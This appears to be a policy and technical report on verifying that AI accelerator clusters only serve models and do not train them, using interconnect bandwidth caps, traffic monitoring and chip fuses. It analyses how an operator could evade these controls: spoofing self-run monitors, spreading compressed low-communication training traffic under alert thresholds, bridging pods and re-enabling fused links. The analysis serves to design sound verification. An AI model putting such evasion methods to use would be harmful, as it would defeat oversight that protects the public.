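# Verifying that AI accelerators and clusters stay inference-only

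## Why serving and training use a network differently

An inference-only cluster is a group of AI accelerators that can run finished AI models for users at a useful speed but cannot efficiently help train a large new one. Accelerators are chips specialized for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs. Inference, or serving, means running a finished model to answer requests. It leaves the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, unchanged, while training changes them. The same chips can do both, so it is hard for a government or company to prove that it is doing only one.

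Such proof would matter most under an agreement that stopped the training of more capable models but let people keep using existing ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of one, which would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations but allow existing services to continue under supervision. To check compliance, the parties could count operations with dedicated security hardware, an approach that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) develops. They could also copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of chips and re-run samples of the work elsewhere. Interconnect limits, a blunter option, cap the rate at which data may pass between groups of accelerators. An inspector can check the cap without access to code, weights or users'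 conversations.

Whether a cap on data rates can separate serving from training depends on the cluster's wiring and on the data each workload sends through it.

### From the chip to the hall

An accelerator shares its package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that hold the model's weights while the model runs. Each server contains several accelerators alongside ordinary processors, each rack holds a stack of servers, and racks fill a hall. Two networks connect the accelerators. The scale-up network uses very fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, within a server or rack. The scale-out network connects servers and racks through network cards and switches, usually over InfiniBand or Ethernet.

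Network speeds are usually quoted in bits per second (Gb/s) and chip speeds in bytes per second (GB/s), with eight bits to the byte. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives about 600 GB/s for NVLink in servers with the A100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2020. Nvidia rates the more recent GB200 at 1.8 TB/s per accelerator counting both directions, or 900 GB/s each way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the scale-out links between accelerators in a data center at 400 Gb/s or more, which is 50 GB/s each way. On these figures, a GB200 exchanges data about eighteen times faster with an accelerator in its own rack than with one elsewhere in the data center.

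The fast zone has also grown. A GB200 rack joins 72 accelerators in one scale-up network. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a recent design from Lucid Computing, a company in this field, uses that rack as its pod. A pod is a group of accelerators with fast links to one another and, under a limit, only slow links to anything outside. The fast links in today's racks already stop at the rack's edge, so a limit changes only the 400 Gb/s that normally leads out. A cap on the main network cards does not affect a server's other outside connections, such as the management network that technicians use and the CPU's own connections.

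### What a training step sends

Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, has 8 billion weights. At two bytes per weight it occupies 16 GB, so it fits on one modern accelerator with room to spare. Training feeds the model a batch of text as tokens (words or fragments of words), compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and computes one correction for each weight. Together, these corrections form the gradient, which is about as large as the model and takes up another 16 GB.

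A single accelerator would take far too long to process the text needed to train a modern model, so developers spread the work across many. The most common method is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Before the next step begins, the groups average their gradients to keep the copies identical. Every group therefore sends 16 GB and receives 16 GB at each step, however little text it has processed. Scher and Thiergart estimate that steps were only about six seconds apart when Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights and a gradient fifty times bigger than this one.

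Pipeline parallelism splits the model into consecutive stages, with the first layers on one group of chips, the next layers on another, and so on. The groups send each other activations, the intermediate results passed from one layer to the next, rather than averaging complete gradients. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations passed between layers for each token are a list of 4,096 numbers, or about 8 KB, and training also sends back a list of corrections of the same size.

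Data parallelism exchanges gradients once per step, while the traffic from pipeline parallelism grows with the number of tokens. For the 8B model, the two produce equal traffic at roughly two million tokens a step, when the activations crossing one cut match the gradients at about 16 GB each way. Someone trying to train through a narrow link would therefore aim to exchange gradients less often with data parallelism, or to shrink the activations with pipeline parallelism.

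Developers also use tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic within a single layer across several chips. These chips exchange data so often that developers keep the traffic on the scale-up network, inside what would be the pod.

### What serving sends

A model receives questions and returns answers as tokens. Scher and Thiergart point out that 17 bits are enough to identify any token in the Llama 3.1 vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries. An answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore about 2 KB. Copies of the model that serve different users do not need to exchange any data.

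Serving a large model does require heavy traffic inside the pod. The model does not fit on one accelerator, so its operator has to split it over several, which exchange activations for every token they generate. The pod must also have room for the KV cache, the working memory that the model keeps for each conversation. If the pod is too small, this traffic has to cross the boundary, and the limit there cripples serving as well as training. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the best models of 2024 needed around ten chips to run, and perhaps 128 to run efficiently.

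Across the boundary, though, training would send much more data than serving. One gradient of the 8B model is as large as seven or eight million of those 1,000-token answers. At 1 Mb/s, a cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest for illustration, an answer would take 17 milliseconds to cross and a gradient would take about a day and a half.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured network traffic between two rented servers with two A100s each. It averaged about 1 GB/s when training Llama 3.1 8B across both servers and about 10 kB/s during distributed serving, a factor of 100,000. The exact factor deserves little weight because the test used only four accelerators, serving traffic rises with the number of requests, and the training method also re-sent pieces of the model's weights at each step, which added traffic beyond the gradients. But it follows from the arithmetic that training produces more traffic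 than serving, and the gap should widen for larger models because gradients grow with model size while tokens do not.

Serving does require one large transfer, because the operator must load the model into a pod before the pod can answer requests. That transfer is as large as a gradient, but it is rare and goes only one way, so a workable scheme can allow for it. A bandwidth cap with no such allowance would leave the pod unusable for a long time after every model update.

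The idea to be tested is that if pods can exchange tokens but not gradients, each can serve but they cannot train together. Pipeline parallelism makes the margin tighter than the gradient comparison suggests, because it sends activations between pods. In the 8B model, an activation is about 4,000 times the size of a token, whereas a gradient is millions of times the size of an answer. The bandwidth cap has to be high enough for a busy pod's tokens but too low to carry activations at a useful rate. At 1 Mb/s, a pipeline split between pods would pass activations for at most about 15 tokens a second, which is far too slow for training, but any improvement in compressing activations would narrow the margin.

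### Who has proposed this, and who would run it

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, described an early version of such a limit in 2024 as a "fixed set" of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes both the fixed set and an adjustable cap on how many chips may interconnect. Scher and Thiergart worked out how network equipment could impose a limit on chips already in use. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body restrict the bandwidth between chips, as well as their arithmetic speed and numerical precision. No agreement known to be in force as of October 2026 uses any such limit. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

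The proposals differ in how they enforce the limit. The manufacturer builds a fused limit into the chip or its package by blowing fuses or leaving circuits out. A firmware lock uses signed low-level software to restrict hardware that could go faster. A topology limit depends only on how the cables, ports and switches are arranged and configured.

Verification involves an operator, who runs the cluster and must show compliance, and an inspector, who checks it. Much of the literature calls them the prover and the verifier. In the trial by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the operator would install the inspector's monitoring program on its own servers and send the inspector the readings. They call this version trivially spoofable because the operator controls the machines that produce the evidence. It might work as a first step between a company and a friendly regulator, but not between rivals.

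### The adversary

Verification should be designed for use between rivals. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. They assume that the state being verified spends billions of dollars on AI, may spend billions more on defeating the verification, and has physical possession of the chips. O'Gara and colleagues also want protection against attackers up to and including states.

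Under this assumption, the way developers train today doesn't show that a state could train in no other way. Developers choose their methods because they are cheap, and Scher and Thiergart warn against inferring what governments could manage from what companies prefer. A method that wastes nine-tenths of the hardware would make no sense for a business, but a government that believes it is in a race might accept it.

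A state can also prepare to train before it violates any limit. It can buy fast switches for a declared purpose, rehearse low-communication training (methods in which groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form) on a few machines, and write replacement firmware in a laboratory while every pod under inspection stays within its cap. When it decides to cheat or leave the agreement, the only work left may be cabling. The time from the first visible act to a working training cluster therefore matters as much as the chance of detection, and the inspector should estimate that time assuming the preparation is already complete.

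Scher and Thiergart aim for verification measures that make a violation orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month training run would then last more than 25 years. They add that weaker measures can still be useful in combination. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much a tenfold slowdown would help against a government with ten times the chips it needs.

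Interconnect limits apply only to pods that have been declared to the inspector. Finding undeclared accelerators is a separate task for chip registries, supply-chain tracking and intelligence services. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which covers the related method of recording cluster traffic, likewise treats undeclared computing as a separate problem outside its scope.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

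Arguments about inference-only hardware often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions.

1. **Is the limit in place?** This is about the present state of the hardware: whether the cap applies now, on every path out of the pod. An undeclared network card is enough to make the answer no, even if the switch beside it has perfect settings.

2. **Can the operator undo it unseen?** Here what counts is the effort, the time and the traces that removal would leave, including between inspections. The operator may not have to defeat the limit everywhere. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a small number of compromised devices could act as a bridge and carry averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters, so a high cost of tampering per chip protects less than it seems to.

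3. **Does it stop the training that matters?** A cap can be real and permanent and still miss its purpose. Training that fits inside one pod never meets it. Low-communication training meets it less often. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates large numbers of answers or action sequences (rollouts) and learns from their scores, consists largely of inference, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin list it among the methods against which interconnect limits may fail.

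A network limit can do well on one criterion and badly on another. A fuse inside the chip may be very hard to reverse, but the manufacturer could not easily lower the cap if someone later found a way to train with a tenth of the traffic. A switch setting is easy to adjust when training methods change, which also makes it easy to change back. The measurements by Sarbakysh and Moskvin help in judging whether a cap would stop training, but they provide little evidence on whether an operator could evade it, because the researchers did not try to secure their monitor against its owner.

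## Setting the bandwidth limit: the calculation and the tests

The illustrative cap of 1 Mb/s per pod in each direction comes from a November 2024 calculation by Scher and Thiergart, which used Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B. Accelerators now serve text many times faster, and low-communication training has improved, so using the method today requires redoing the calculation with new inputs.

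### From gradients and tokens to 1 Mb/s

Scher and Thiergart took their pod size from Meta, which did most of the training on groups of 128 H100s (Nvidia accelerators from 2022), with one complete copy of the model in each group. At two bytes per weight, the model's gradient is about 810 GB. Each pod sends and receives that much in every 6.2-second step, or about 131 GB/s in each direction. This is a minimum because it assumes that a central server does the averaging, and the schemes developers use move more data per pod.

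Token traffic depends on whether the model is reading a prompt (prefill) or writing an answer (decode). Prefill is much faster because the model can process all the words of the prompt at once, but it has to generate the answer one token at a time. Meta reported about 5,000 tokens per second for prefill on 16 accelerators, and about 1,000 for decode. On 128 accelerators, prefill would reach 40,000 tokens per second, which at 17 bits per token is 85 KB/s. Decode would need only 17 KB/s. Scher and Thiergart used the higher figure, which assumes the pod does only prefill. As a check, they calculated how fast the same pods took in text during training and got 45 KB/s.

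The ratio between 131 GB/s and 85 KB/s is about 1.5 million. Almost any cap between the two would work if training had to exchange full gradients at every step, but training can send much less in two ways, which can be combined.

One way to reduce traffic is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps without communicating with the others. It then sends the difference between its starting and ending weights, called a pseudo-gradient. The pods average these differences, apply the result to the shared weights, and start the next round from the same place. With 500 steps per round, traffic falls 500-fold. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the average is a poorer correction than one computed at every step. In the original experiments, on a model with 150 million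 weights, 500 steps did almost no harm. In a follow-up with 1.1 billion weights, results were slightly worse at 125 steps and worse still at 500. Scher and Thiergart settled on a factor of 100.

The other way is to compress what the pods exchange. A sender can transmit only the largest entries of an update (sparsification) and round each of them to a few bits (quantization). It records whatever it left out and adds that to the next update, so small corrections that keep pointing the same way eventually get through. Scher and Thiergart relied on CocktailSGD, a 2023 method that shrank gradients 117-fold without hurting the result when fine-tuning an existing model, which is an easier case than training a new one. They rounded this factor to 100 and multiplied it by the factor from the first method to get an allowance of 10,000, and they said this multiplication was rough.

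With the allowance, a pod has to move 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart wanted to slow training about 100-fold, so they divided that rate by roughly 100 to get a limit of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s). Without the exception for model loading, Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days to load at that speed.

The allowance uses up nearly all of the original gap between training and serving, reducing it from a factor of 1.5 million to about 150 (13.1 MB/s against 85 KB/s). After the desired 100-fold slowdown, only a factor of about 1.5 remains. A pod reading prompts at full speed would already fill two-thirds of the link, so there is very little room for error in either direction.

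Scher and Thiergart also checked the cap against pipeline parallelism. They imagined an operator who claims to be serving a model on 128 pods of 128 H100s but is training one huge model split into 128 stages. To favor the cheater, they assumed an unusually narrow model that passes 5,000 numbers per token between stages, compared with 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B. At 16 bits per number, a 1 Mb/s link carries 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the activations 100-fold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training rate of 2.6 million.

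That hundredfold compression was a guess in 2024. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review of the field, reports that the company Pluralis Research has since compressed activations by up to 100 times by forcing each layer's output into a small subspace, and has used this method to train a model with 8 billion weights. The remaining factor of 2,000 is still a comfortable margin. Reducing it to 100 would take another twentyfold improvement at much larger scale. For now, exchanging updates rarely and in compressed form is the more serious threat to a 1 Mb/s cap.

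### The experiment of July 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin compared this calculation with real traffic. They rented two servers joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. The two A100s in each server communicated over PCIe, a computer's standard expansion bus, at about 32 GB/s, roughly a twentieth of the speed NVLink would have provided.

For training, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on web text for 400 steps, then did a similar run with a smaller mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks. For serving, they used Llama 2 70B to generate text answers of up to 1,024 tokens, Stable Diffusion XL to generate images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and Wan2.2 to generate five-second video clips. They then simulated cheating by training Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, with 500 steps between exchanges.

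| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Training, exchange at every step | 2 to 3 GB/s, continuous |
| Training with DiLoCo | nothing, then spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Serving text | about 10 KB/s |
| Serving images | bursts of about 700 KB/s |
| Serving video | below the image figure |

A small program on each server counted bytes and packets, and a database collected the counts every 15 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin set two alerts, one for traffic above 1 MB/s and one for more than 2 GB in an hour. Ordinary training traffic was at least 2,000 times the first limit. DiLoCo cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its spikes still set off the alert.

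The DiLoCo experiment shows that the alerts catch plain DiLoCo, but it doesn't show that they catch the methods that large low-communication runs now use. The researchers reduced only the frequency of the exchanges and left the updates uncompressed. With the hundredfold compression that Scher and Thiergart allow for, the whole run would have moved about 1 GB, half the second alert's hourly limit. Spread out evenly, that traffic would also have stayed under the first alert's limit.

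Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep prohibited training from finishing in a reasonable time. They did not test this, but a rough check is possible from their totals. Ordinary training would stall, because each step must send a 16 GB gradient, which would take almost four and a half hours. The DiLoCo run would do much better, sending its 100 GB in a little over a day, compared with about an hour and a half for the uncapped baseline (10 TB at 2 GB/s). That is at most a twentyfold slowdown, well short of the hundredfold target, and compression would remove most of it.

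Among serving workloads, image generation is the one that could exceed the limits. The measured 700 KB/s came from one request every two seconds, or about 1.4 MB per image. At one request per second, the same four accelerators would break the 1 MB/s threshold. The hourly alert would trigger at a lower rate, because 2 GB in an hour averages only 560 KB/s. Continuous image generation at the measured rate would pass 2 GB in about 48 minutes. Stronger image compression would help, but a commercial pod with dozens of accelerators would handle far more requests, and its traffic would grow in proportion.

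Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that the cap should depend on what a cluster serves and how often, and their protocol lets an operator negotiate a higher one by showing an unusual need. That is sensible for a company that cooperates with its regulator, but a hostile operator could declare an image service, get the higher cap and serve text instead. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping most pods text-only and placing the few that handle larger files under extra oversight, which limits the damage.

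The units are easy to confuse. Scher and Thiergart propose a limit of 1 Mb/s (megabits), while the alert threshold in the experiment was 1 MB/s (megabytes), or 8 Mb/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend 1 to 10 Mb/s in their proposed protocol, a range that includes both values. When communication is the bottleneck, though, training runs eight times faster with a cap of 8 Mb/s than with one of 1 Mb/s.

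Besides running on machines the operator controls, the monitoring has other gaps. It watched the main Ethernet card and the PCIe bus but not the management network. Because it sampled every 15 seconds, short bursts could also escape the rate alert and be caught only by the hourly total. A device that enforces the cap, instead of reporting on it afterwards, would not have this sampling weakness.

### How much traffic serving creates now

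Scher and Thiergart got their serving figure by scaling up from 16 accelerators, which they named as a major source of error. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's newer estimate is much higher, at up to about 10,000 tokens per second for each accelerator running DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-weight model. At that rate and two bytes per token, a pod of 72 would exchange 1.4 MB/s, which is above the threshold from their experiment and more than eleven times the 2024 cap. Under a 1 Mb/s limit, the pod could use less than a tenth of its capacity.

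The bandwidth needed for training has barely changed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the gradient of the same model at 1.3 TB and a typical step at 10 seconds, which makes about 134 GB/s each way. The 10,000-fold allowance reduces this to 13 MB/s, almost exactly what Llama 3.1 405B needed. Low-communication training now needs about 9 times as much bandwidth as serving, down from about 150 times on the 2024 figures. A cap that lets this pod serve text at full speed can therefore slow such a training run by at most about ninefold.

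Compressing the tokens could make up much of the difference. Scher and Thiergart expect that it could reduce the 17 bits per token to less than one. At one bit, the 72-accelerator pod would send and receive 90 KB/s and fit under 1 Mb/s again. Their estimate is optimistic, and they did not test it, but operators would have a reason to try compression if the alternative were idle hardware.

Lucid Computing recommends a far higher cap of 1 Gb/s, or 125 MB/s, per rack. Its calculation assumes a GB200 rack serving a model with an estimated 6 trillion weights. Such a rack could read at most 450,000 tokens per second, or 1.8 MB/s as plain text. Web protocols and encryption would raise this to 5 or 6 MB/s, and prompts full of images would raise it to between 30 and 60 MB/s. The recommended cap is about double the worst case.

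Lucid Computing discloses that an AI system wrote the appendix containing those estimates, and at least one input looks too high. The appendix assumes that the rack sustains 360 quadrillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the same rack at 162 quadrillion in 16-bit arithmetic, which implies an 8-bit peak of about 324 quadrillion, and real workloads stay well below the peak. The error probably doubles the serving estimate, a small effect compared with the thousandfold difference between this cap and the one from 2024. Most of that difference comes from allowing for images and from leaving a wide margin so that honest operators never notice the limit.

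A separate limit for each direction would recover some of what is lost. Prompts, especially images, come into the pod, while Lucid Computing estimates that text answers going out need only 1 to 2 MB/s. The outgoing limit can therefore stay tight even where the incoming one has to allow images or video. This restricts ordinary and low-communication training, because a pod taking part in either has to send its updates out. Scher and Thiergart recommend setting the two limits individually, according to the work an operator declares. Separate limits help less against reinforcement learning, where a pod may only need to send out text.

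### How large a pod has to be

All these serving figures assume that the model fits inside the pod and that only questions and answers cross the boundary. Memory therefore sets the minimum pod size. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B does not fit in the 640 GB of a server with eight H100s. Lucid Computing's 6-trillion-weight model would take 6 TB of the rack's 13.5 TB at one byte per weight, leaving about 7 TB for the KV cache and other working data. The 128 H100s that Scher and Thiergart chose hold about 10 TB, so the two designs have pods with similar amounts of memory.

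Two common ways of making serving cheaper increase the size. The first is expert parallelism, in which operators spread the alternative blocks, or experts, of a mixture-of-experts model over many accelerators so that each expert receives a large batch of tokens at once. This creates heavy traffic, because each token's activations have to travel to the chosen experts and back at every mixture-of-experts layer.

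Sarbakysh and Moskvin, citing DeepSeek's 2025 account of its own system, note that production services often use dozens of accelerators across many servers, and that a single model can be split across up to the low hundreds of accelerators. A bandwidth cap between those servers would severely slow the service. In Lucid Computing's example, each token's activations take up 32 KB, so even a 1 Gb/s link could carry only about 3,800 tokens per second across a single cut through the model, less than a hundredth of the rack's estimated reading speed.

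The second practice puts prefill and decode on different machines. Prefill needs mostly arithmetic and decode mostly memory bandwidth, so an operator can tune separate machines for each. But the prefill machine then has to send the decode machine the KV cache for the entire prompt. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72.7-billion-weight model with 80 layers, each of which stores eight pairs of 128-number lists for every token. At two bytes per number, this makes 328 KB per token, compared with about two bytes for the token itself. The cache for a 2,000-token prompt is therefore about 650 MB, which would take almost an hour and a half to cross a 1 Mb/s link and about five seconds to cross a 1 Gb/s link.

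A busy service transfers caches continuously. At the 40,000 tokens per second from the 2024 calculation, the transfers would take 13 GB/s, a tenth of the uncompressed gradient traffic of Llama 3.1 405B. If prefill and decode ran in different pods, serving would need about a thousand times more bandwidth than the low-communication training that the cap is meant to prevent. The cache would have to be a hundred times smaller to fit under even Lucid Computing's limit.

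So the boundary has to enclose a complete serving unit, including all its experts and both its prefill and decode machines. For a model that fits in one rack, that means about 72 accelerators on current Nvidia hardware. A unit of 100 or 200 accelerators needs a pod of several racks joined by full-speed scale-out links, and the inspector has to check that those links connect only the racks in that pod. Operators also have a motive to overstate their needs, because a larger pod allows more training inside the boundary, where the bandwidth limit doesn't apply. Lucid Computing would give each pod only the hardware it needs to serve the largest permitted model with reasonable efficiency. The parties would have to agree on that model's size.

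### Whether the margin still holds

The 10,000-fold allowance combined two results that nobody had shown together at scale. Covenant-72B, now the largest published run of the DiLoCo type according to Rahman, used both. Lidin and colleagues trained it on about twenty groups of eight B200s, Nvidia accelerators of the GB200's generation, with 30 steps between exchanges and updates compressed 146-fold. After every 20 minutes of computing, the groups spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates over links limited to 110 Mb/s up and 500 Mb/s down. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run that trained a model one-seventh the size, had needed more than eight minutes. Counted from the 16-bit gradients in the 2024 calculation, the total saving is about 2,200-fold, which is still within the allowance. The compression settings imply updates of about 2 GB, but the stated upload speed and time allow for only half that, so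 each group sent between 0.8 and 1.6 MB/s on average. A 1 Mb/s cap would have slowed the run by a factor of 6 to 13. It would have slowed pods of 128 H100s, which compute about seven times faster, by a factor of 40 to 90. A 1 MB/s cap would hardly have affected the original groups. 0G Labs (2026) claims an even larger run, with 107 billion weights over 1 Gb/s links in July 2025, but only in a press release, and the company was still retraining the model for public release. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Charles and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work, mainly to keep training going when hardware fails. On this evidence, a 1 Mb/s cap still leaves a margin for large pods, though a thinner one than in 2024, while a 1 MB/s cap leaves none for small pods.

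It is unclear which bandwidth cap is safe partly because caps are quoted without the computing power of the pods they apply to. The same link slows a large pod much more than a small one, because a large pod finishes its steps sooner and has more data to exchange per hour. The table below divides each rate by the pod's speed in H100 equivalents, using Rahman's figures for the different chips.

| Cap or link | Accelerators behind it | Rate per H100 equivalent |
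|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart: 1 Mb/s | 128 H100s | 0.008 Mb/s |
| Rahman, slowest simulated link: 10 Mb/s | 16 H100s or equal | 0.6 Mb/s |
| Lidin and colleagues, upload link: 110 Mb/s | 8 B200s | 6 Mb/s |
| Lucid Computing: 1 Gb/s | 72 accelerators in a GB200 rack | 6 Mb/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, alert: 1 MB/s | 2 A100s | 13 Mb/s |

Lucid Computing's cap allows about as much outgoing traffic per unit of computing power as the links Lidin and colleagues used to train a model while keeping their accelerators busy 94.5 percent of the time, so it would do little to slow the training of a model that size. This is consistent with Lucid Computing's estimate of at least a 350-fold slowdown, which is for a new model with ten times as many weights as the one the rack was built to serve. Training such a model would take the memory of 36 to 71 racks to hold a single copy, so even the traffic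 within one copy would have to cross the capped links.

Rahman simulated an evader who wants to complete 10²⁵ training operations within about two years, using scattered groups each no faster than 16 H100s. The hardware would cost $12.9 million with 1 Gb/s links, $30.7 million with 100 Mb/s and $118.6 million with 30 Mb/s. At 10 Mb/s the cost jumps to $2.79 billion, because the evader needs 3,082 groups instead of 168. He did not model 1 Mb/s. The exact figures should be treated with caution because he fitted the model's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then extrapolated far beyond that range. Even so, the results suggest that for groups of this size, most of the deterrence comes from limits below 30 Mb/s, or about 2 Mb/s per H100.

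Rahman regards bandwidth caps as a poor countermeasure because an evader with expensive hardware can buy a faster internet connection. But the evader he considers is hiding from the inspector. In a declared pod, the inspector knows where the link is and can hold it far below the speed of a home connection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin distinguish their question from his on this basis.

An agreement would do better to fix the method for calculating the cap than the number itself. It could set the cap per unit of computing power, derive it from the token traffic of the permitted models, and recalculate it whenever hardware or training methods change, as Lucid Computing recommends for its own figures. How often it would need recalculating depends on the pace of research. Epoch AI found that the computing power used in low-communication training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, although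 at the end of 2025 the largest of these runs were still about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that if AI systems become able to invent training algorithms quickly, there may be no fundamental reason for bandwidth limits to slow AI research at all. In that case, a yearly review could come too late.

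## Limits built into the chip

A manufacturer can restrict a chip's links when it designs the circuit, packages the finished die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuit), or tests and configures the packaged part. The earlier it does this, the harder the limit is to undo.

### Where a manufacturer can cut a link

Each fast link begins near the edge of the die, where a block of circuitry turns data into a rapid stream of electrical pulses. Wires carry the pulses through the package to contacts on its underside, then across the circuit board. An accelerator's total bandwidth is the combined bandwidth of many such links. The engineer Glenn Lockwood counts 18 NVLink ports on every accelerator in a GB200 rack, so each port supplies 100 GB/s of the 1.8 TB/s total.

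The most permanent limit is to leave the link circuits out of the design. Nobody can add them to a finished die, so an operator who wants them needs a different chip.

A manufacturer can also keep the circuits but give them no wires out of the package. To undo this, someone would have to lift the die off its package and mount it on a new one. Thousands of very fine connections join the die to its HBM, and no published work appears to show a working accelerator after such a move. The protection is much weaker if the wires are missing from the circuit board instead, because workshops in China already take graphics processors off gaming cards and solder them onto boards of a different design.

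The cheapest method is to disable links with one-time fuses after the chip is built. Manufacturers use fuses on nearly every large chip to record serial numbers and disable defective parts. For example, the full H100 design has 144 processor blocks, and Nvidia's server version has 132 of them enabled.

The fuse is a tiny element that a strong current changes permanently, and it stores a single one or zero. When the chip starts up, other circuits read that value and turn the link on or leave it off accordingly. Despite its name, the fuse usually does not sit in the link and break it, so the strength of the limit depends on what lies between the fuse and the link.

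In a strong design, the fuse feeds the link's on-off switch directly, and no other signal can reach the switch. In a weaker design, the chip copies the fuse values into ordinary memory cells at startup, and those cells control the link. Engineers have good reason to prefer the weaker design because it lets them test settings before blowing any fuses. But a debugging mode, firmware or an electrical disturbance during copying can leave a different value in the cells. An inspector who reads the fuse will then see that it is blown and wrongly conclude that the link is off.

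In 2024 Raspberry Pi, a maker of small computers, offered a prize to anyone who could defeat the security of its RP2350 microcontroller. The engineer Aedan Cullen won a share of it by re-enabling processor cores and a debugging port that the chip's one-time fuses were supposed to have disabled permanently. This shows that a disabled function can be restored even if the fuse itself is permanent. The RP2350 is far simpler than an accelerator, though, so the attack is little evidence of how hard the same thing would be on an Nvidia part.

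### The A800 and H800

The main precedent for limiting bandwidth at the factory is an export rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It required a license to sell China any chip that combined high arithmetic speed with a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more, not counting traffic to memory. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" that rate, so a cap that customers could lift in software would not have been enough. Its standard of evidence was much less demanding, since it took the rate to be the highest figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

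Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for China. Lenovo Press, which publishes guides to Lenovo's products, lists NVLink speed as the only difference, at 400 GB/s instead of the A100's 600. The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* put its NVLink speed at around 300 GB/s, citing Reuters. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that ran thousands of H800s, later gave 400 GB/s, down from the H100's 900. Nvidia therefore cut NVLink speed by a third on the A800 and, by DeepSeek's figure, by a little over half on the H800.

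Nvidia made the cut by reducing the number of working links rather than the speed of each one, but how it did so is not public. *Unveiling the Foundations of GPU Computing-2*, from the network equipment vendor FS Community, lists eight NVLink links on the A800 and twelve on the A100, all at 50 GB/s. *test GPU server multiGPU performance* (daydreamatnight, 2023), a user's test of a server with eight A800s, also shows Nvidia's software reporting eight links between each pair. Neither source shows whether the other four are missing, unwired, fused off or disabled by firmware. Nvidia told AI Business, in *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, that the hardware keeps the A800 within the limit and that it "cannot be programmed to exceed it." Nvidia declined to disclose the exact differences for the H800.

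In eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*, Nvidia says that the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022. The US government told Nvidia only in late August that the A100 would need a license, and fabricating a wafer of such chips takes about three months. Unless Nvidia had earlier warning, the first A800s were probably ordinary A100 dies with some links disabled afterwards. If so, the circuits for those links are still on the chip.

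### What DeepSeek did with the H800

According to DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (December 2024), the company trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips. V3 has 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The main training phase took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on that cluster. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, the training used 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

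DeepSeek completed its training run despite the slower links, but it had to work around them. It avoided tensor parallelism during training, sent each token to experts on no more than four servers, and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks, about 15 percent, for moving data. That share gives a rough idea of the communication overhead, but an H100 cluster would have had part of that overhead too. DeepSeek published no comparison run on H100s, so the overhead added by the slower links is unknown.

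Nvidia also cut the H800's bandwidth in the wrong place for an inference-only limit. It slowed the links inside the pod by a factor of 2.25 but left the network cards that lead out of the server at their full 400 Gb/s per accelerator. Seventy-two accelerators with such cards can send a combined 28.8 Tb/s, so Lucid Computing's cap of 1 Gb/s per rack would cut that nearly 29,000-fold. Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mb/s for 128 accelerators would cut bandwidth by a factor of about 50 million. The H800's history is good evidence that halving a link does not prevent frontier training, but it doesn't show whether cuts thousands of times deeper would.

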